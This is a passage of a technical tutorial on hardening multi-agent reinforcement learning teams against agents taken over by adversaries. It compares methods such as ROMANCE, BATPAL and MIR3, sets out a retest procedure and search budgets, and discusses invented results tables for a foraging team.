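A full takeover is an even larger change. When Kazari and Dán tested a finished ROMANCE team in 2s3z, it won 97% of its games without an attack, 23% against BATPAL's band 1 adversary and 5% against ACT. They point out that the comparison is unfair, since ROMANCE prepares teams for a limited number of altered actions. Still, it shows that a team that does well against many limited attackers may not do well against a full takeover.

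The forced actions can also be poor attacks. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observed that attacks that force the lowest-value actions often made StarCraft units move back and forth, because QMIX's estimates for bad actions are unreliable. Their own attack splits the team into two random groups, hides each from the other, and pushes one group towards actions that have as little as possible to do with the other group's. Teams under this attack retreated steadily, and teams trained only on low-value attacks struggled against it. Most of the robust methods in the comparison, which included ROMANCE, also did much worse when one or two randomly chosen units were disabled. A team trained against many attackers can therefore still cope badly with losing a member, which the removal baseline measures.

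BATPAL has a different weakness, because at any time it searches for only one attack in each band, the one that hurts the current team most. Suppose one hostile forager deserts, another blocks a doorway, and each leaves the reference team with 10, which puts both in the same band. The team may learn to manage without the deserter but forget how to get past the blocked doorway. PSRO would keep both adversaries if it found them, but it may find only one.

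A trainer could combine the methods by adding ROMANCE's and BATPAL's adversaries to PSRO's meta-game as extra columns. If the adversaries' powers fit the takeover specification, adding them can't raise the game's value, so it can only make the estimate of the worst case more realistic. The trainer would have to run extra games to fill the new columns. An equilibrium solver would probably give BATPAL's milder adversaries little or no probability, so the trainer would need to set a minimum for them, as in PRD.

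## Testing the hardened team again

After adversarial training, a team needs another takeover test with adversaries it hasn't trained against. The runner that Gleave and colleagues retrained and the message filter that Xue and colleagues built both coped with the adversary they had trained against, but did badly against a new one.

### Why the training adversaries flatter the team

Adversarial training selects team policies that do well against the training adversaries, so a good score against those adversaries partly reflects that selection. Each adversary also learned to exploit an earlier version of the team, and nobody has yet searched for the final version's weaknesses.

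*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) tests four robust training methods against the disturbances they trained with and against newly trained adversaries. All four held up well in the first test and failed in the second. Three of them (M3DDPG, ROMAX and ERNIE) had trained only with small deviations, so the adversaries in the second test were more powerful as well as new. The failure of the fourth, ROM-Q, is more informative because it does train against hostile agents. The paper attributes this failure to the adversaries it trained against, which stayed weak because the training had to cover many possible sets of hostile agents.

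### The procedure

1. **Freeze the team.** The tester chooses the final version and all its settings first, without using any adversary that will count in the results.
2. **Train new adversaries from scratch.** Every team in the comparison gets the same budget. With four positions, three training methods and five seeds, this takes 60 runs. The tester can also continue training the old adversaries, but these may stay close to attacks that the team already knows.
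3. **Add adversaries that need no new training.** These include idle, random and scripted policies, the old adversaries, and adversaries trained against other teams. If one from another team does more damage than all the new ones, the new training missed an attack.
4. **Take over more agents than in training.** A team of four has six possible pairs. The tester reports these results separately, with a removal baseline that leaves out both agents.
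5. **Measure again.** The most damaging adversary for each position plays new episodes, as in the first test.

Results for one hostile agent may be a poor guide to results for two. Zhu and colleagues derived an upper bound on the extra safety cost that attacks on observations can cause. The bound grows with the square of the number of compromised agents but only linearly with the size of the changes to their observations. Actual damage may grow more slowly than the bound.

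Changing the team size can matter too. *Learning to Contest* studies a game in which agents claim a shared resource or yield it, and a defector tries to collect as much as it can. In the hardest version, where contested units lose 90% of their value, a policy trained with six agents let a lone defector take about nine times its fair share in a team of 24. The other agents reacted later in the larger team because one defector changed their overall picture of the group less.

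### How wide the search has to be

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) measured how much a robustness score depends on the choice of attackers. They worked with single simulated robots whose observations an attacker can change slightly. They trained one type of attacker with 432 settings against each of six robust training methods. The strongest 5% of settings overlapped little between methods, so a tester who tunes the attacker against one team and reuses those settings on another may overrate the second team's robustness.

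In the full evaluation, each robot faced 2,328 attackers of three types, compared with the 30 to 200 that Andam and colleagues describe as typical. PA-ATLA, a method that trains a robot against a learned attacker, protected its walking robot much less against one type than against the other two. The robot scored 5,781 without an attack. The strongest new attacker of the type it had trained with cut its score to 3,737, and the strongest of a second type cut it to 4,701. The third type, which learns a value function for the robot and uses it to choose misleading observations, cut the score to 1,624.

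These scores may still be somewhat too high, because Andam and colleagues chose the final settings of each training method by testing against the same full set of attackers they used for the reported scores.

They also found that averages over attackers can mislead. In one comparison of five robots, a robot that failed catastrophically against some attackers ranked first by both mean and median. They recommend the minimum or the conditional value at risk, the average over the worst share of attackers, such as the worst 5%. For a takeover test, the minimum has the advantage that adding weak adversaries can't raise it. Adding them can raise the average of the worst 5%, because that 5% then includes more attackers.

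Evaluating the six methods with a search this wide took about 8,292 hours of processor time per task. Random samples of 7 to 56 settings never found a stronger attack than the full grid, but the larger samples came close, so a few dozen random settings may be a reasonable start when less processor time is available.

Even repeating the same attack can expose more failures. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) includes a test with four agents on an eight-by-eight grid. Starting the attacker's search from five random points instead of one, and keeping the worst result, lowered the team's success rate by 3 to 8 percentage points.

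The paper also reports three training runs of one robust method. Their average success rates under attack were 94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%, but their success rates under the worst attack condition were 72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%. To make a claim about a training method, a tester therefore needs to harden several teams and report the lowest return of each.

The test should also include simple scripts. In the hardest version of the game in *Learning to Contest*, a newly trained defector took 1.20 times its fair share, while a script that always claimed the resource took 3.93 times. The trained defector had learned to avoid punishment by waiting until the last quarter of the game. *Learning to Contest* therefore reports the worse of the two results.

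Part of that difference may arise because the trained defector maximised the amount it received, while the score measures its share of everything delivered. A defector that provokes wasteful conflict can get a larger share of a smaller total. A tester should check that the adversary is trained on the same quantity that is reported in the results.

### Whether robustness carries over

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, published in October 2025, is the largest test of whether a team that copes with one disturbance also copes with others. Its 82,620 experiments cover 18 tasks, 34 configurations of the training method, 27 kinds of evaluation and five seeds. The study counts every evaluation as an experiment, so this total represents only about 3,060 trained teams.

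The tasks come from four simulated environments based on real robots or real data: a pair of robot hands, a swarm of quadrotors, traffic signals and a power grid. Of the 13 disturbances, six affect observations, six affect actions, and one changes physical properties such as mass. The observation and action disturbances are random, greedy or learned, and each targets either one agent or all of them.

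The study separates robustness from resilience. Robustness is the return while the disturbance continues. To measure resilience, the researchers start a new episode from the state the disturbance produced and let the team continue undisturbed. The equivalent in a takeover test is to restore the hostile agent's original policy partway through a game and measure how well the team recovers.

Teams with higher clean returns also tended to be more robust to mild disturbances, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances grew more severe. The action disturbances were fairly mild because a hostile policy replaced the agents' own with a weight of only 0.1 when it affected every agent and 0.2 when it affected one, compared with 1 in a full takeover. If the trend continues, a high clean return will be little help in predicting how a team copes with a full takeover.

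Robustness to disturbed observations didn't reliably carry over to disturbed actions or changes in the environment, and robustness to disturbances of one agent didn't reliably carry over to disturbances of all agents. The study calls these kinds of robustness uncorrelated, but its statistical tests show only that the correlations differ between categories, not that they are zero.

The tests may also overstate the evidence. Thirteen disturbances form 78 distinct pairs, but the published degrees of freedom imply 156 values, so the analysis seems to have counted each pair twice. The result for one agent versus all agents was barely significant and might not remain so after a correction. Still, it agrees with M3DDPG's poor results against a single hostile agent.

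### Separating the defence from ordinary tuning

In the same study, hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, mattered more than the learning algorithm in nine of the 18 tasks. It helped to let the critic learn faster than the policy, to use the Leaky ReLU activation function, and to save the best version of a team instead of the last one. Some common techniques, including giving all agents the same network, did harm on average.

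With the best settings for each task, clean performance rose by 52.60% on average, robustness by 34.78% and resilience by 60.34%. None of these gains required an adversary in training. The gains would probably be smaller in new tests, because the researchers chose the settings and the saved versions using the same kinds of scores they reported.

The researchers then applied the chosen settings to ERNIE, which trains teams to react less sharply to small disturbances. Clean performance rose by 89.43%, robustness by 65.83% and resilience by 82.96%. So a robust training method can look much better or worse depending on settings unrelated to its defence.

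This matters whenever someone compares a carefully tuned hardened team with an ordinary team that uses default settings. The returns in this invented example are the lowest that any adversary achieved.

| | Default settings | Tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 9 | 12 |
| Adversarial training | 10.5 | 13 |

The tuned hardened team scores 4 points higher than the ordinary team with default settings, but tuning the ordinary team gains 3 of those points, so adversarial training adds only 1 to a tuned team. In a fair comparison, both training methods get the same tuning budget and the same rule for choosing settings. If that rule uses returns under attack, the final test needs different adversaries from those used for tuning.

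### A defence that trains without adversaries

MIR3, the method introduced in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization*, is a useful comparison because it never meets an adversary in training. The team plays ordinary games, but its reward at each step becomes

$$r_t - \lambda I(h_t; a_t),$$

where $I(h_t;a_t)$ is the mutual information between the agents' histories and their actions, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. As in the earlier attack based on influence, this measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

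Suppose an agent's ally advances half the time and retreats otherwise. If the agent always copies its ally, the mutual information is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the agent copies it 70% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the mutual information is about 0.08, and if the agent ignores it, the mutual information is 0. The penalty therefore teaches the agent to follow its ally only where this earns enough reward, so a hostile ally has fewer ways to mislead it.

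The penalty discourages useful responses to enemies along with dangerous dependence on allies, since both pass through the agent's history. In one StarCraft battle, values of $\lambda$ above 0.0005 ruined the team's performance with and without an attack. Computing the mutual information exactly is also infeasible, so MIR3 trains another network to estimate an upper bound on it.

The paper claims that the penalised return is a lower bound on robustness:

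$$J(\pi) \ge \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r_t - \lambda I(h_t;a_t)\big].$$

The proof assumes that all histories are equally likely when averaged over the possible attacks. According to the paper, this assumption may not hold, and the bound can be loose.

A more basic limitation is that $J(\pi)$ adds the team's clean performance to its average performance under the worst attacks. If returns can't be negative, a team with a clean return of 20 and a return of 0 under attack still satisfies the inequality, because the right-hand side is at most 20. So the theorem doesn't guarantee any particular return under attack, and the evidence for MIR3 comes from its experiments.

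Those experiments used a sound retest. The researchers trained five teams with each method, froze them and trained a new adversary for every agent. In six StarCraft battles and a task in which ten robots gather in one place, MIR3 had higher average returns under attack than M3DDPG, ROMAX, ERNIE and ROM-Q, wherever those methods could be used. Its returns were also higher with two hostile agents. One hostile unit had made the original StarCraft battles impossible to win, so the researchers gave each team an extra unit.

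MIR3 took 3% to 17% longer than ordinary training. ROM-Q took about four times as long as ordinary training in the gathering task.

The researchers also tried the gathering task with ten small wheeled robots in a two-by-two-metre arena. MIR3's average reward was 14.29% higher than that of the best competing method. Both the teams and the adversaries had learned in simulation, so the experiment tests how existing attacks and defences transfer to real robots. An adversary that trained on the real robots might find other weaknesses.

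These results all average over the position of the hostile agent, so they don't show how each team does when its most critical member turns hostile. The paper also notes that adversarial training may work better when there are few possible attacks to prepare for, and a team of four with one hostile agent has only four possible victims. Retesting a MIR3 team alongside the hardened one shows whether training with adversaries was worth the extra computation.

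### A results table for a team of four

Suppose the foraging team from the earlier example goes through adversarial training. Its operator still requires a return of at least 10 when any one agent is hostile. A wider search against the original team found no attack more damaging than the one found in the first test. The hardened team now faces a search of the same size as that wider one.

For comparison, the tester trains an informed team, whose loyal agents know from the start who is hostile, and trains new adversaries against it too. All the numbers are invented.

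| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original team, strongest adversary found | 11 | 9 | 14 | 7 | 10.25 | 7 |
| Hardened team, clean return | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Hardened team, agent absent | 16 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 14 | 8 |
| Hardened team, training adversaries | 15 | 15 | 16 | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Hardened team, new adversaries | 14 | 13 | 15 | 5 | 11.75 | 5 |
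| Informed team, new adversaries | 15 | 15 | 15 | 9 | 13.5 | 9 |

The hardened team just meets the requirement against its training adversaries. It fails against new ones, earning only 5 when agent 4 is hostile. The removal baseline gives an early warning of this failure. The team earns 10 with agent 4's training adversary but only 8 with agent 4 absent, so that adversary was helping the team more than hurting it.

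The average return under attack rose from 10.25 to 11.75, while the return with agent 4 hostile fell from 7 to 5. Adversarial training can easily produce this result if it picks each victim equally often, because the total gain of 8 points across the first three positions outweighs the loss of 2 in the fourth. If an attacker can choose its victim, though, the hardened team is worse than the original. Its clean return is also one point lower.

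Both teams earn 8 without agent 4's help, so the decline comes from active harm, which has grown from 1 point to 3. The hardened team has probably picked up a habit that a taken-over agent 4 can exploit. The trainer could give the adversary control of agent 4 more often in training, or let the adversary choose which agent to take over.

With agent 4 hostile, the informed team earns 9 points, compared with 5 for the hardened team. Some of this gap may come from the hardened team not knowing who is hostile, and better detection could recover that part. But even the informed team falls short of 10, which suggests that the operator may need a second strong forager or a lower requirement. The informed team's score is weak evidence of what is possible, because another informed team might do better. Kazari and Dán found that agents given the adversary's true type can do worse than agents that estimate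 it.

### When to stop training adversaries

After an adversary has held the team below the requirement on new episodes, the tester may keep searching to find out how bad the failure is or to collect different attacks for the next round of training.

If no adversary succeeds, the tester has to stop at some point without proof that the team is safe. Suppose 20 independent runs for one position all leave the team above 10. If each run had a 14% chance of finding a failure, all 20 would miss it about 5% of the time, because $0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$. After 60 unsuccessful runs, the same calculation gives a chance of about 5% per run. These figures apply only to the training method the tester used, and another method might find a failure on its first run.

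A tester should therefore set the budget in advance and divide it among several training methods. If an adversary is still improving when its run ends, the run was too short, and the tester should extend the runs for every team in the comparison. Once several seeds of one method reach the same return, the remaining budget is probably better used on a different method than on more seeds.

If the trainer uses a new adversary to repair the team, that adversary becomes a training adversary, so the repaired team needs another test against adversaries it hasn't met.

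### What to disclose

Readers can judge a claim of robustness only if they know how hard the tester tried to disprove it. A useful account includes:

- the takeover specification, and how the trainer chose the team's settings and final version;
- the number and length of the adversary runs, the training methods, the range of settings, and any runs that failed;
- the clean return, the removal baseline and the lowest return for each position, with the number of episodes;
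- separate results for each independently trained team;
- the source of each adversary, whether old, new, scripted or trained against another team.

The range of settings deserves particular attention because, as Andam and colleagues note, earlier work often leaves it out. Publishing the adversaries lets other researchers check the results and reuse the attacks in transfer tests on their own teams, if those teams haven't trained against them.
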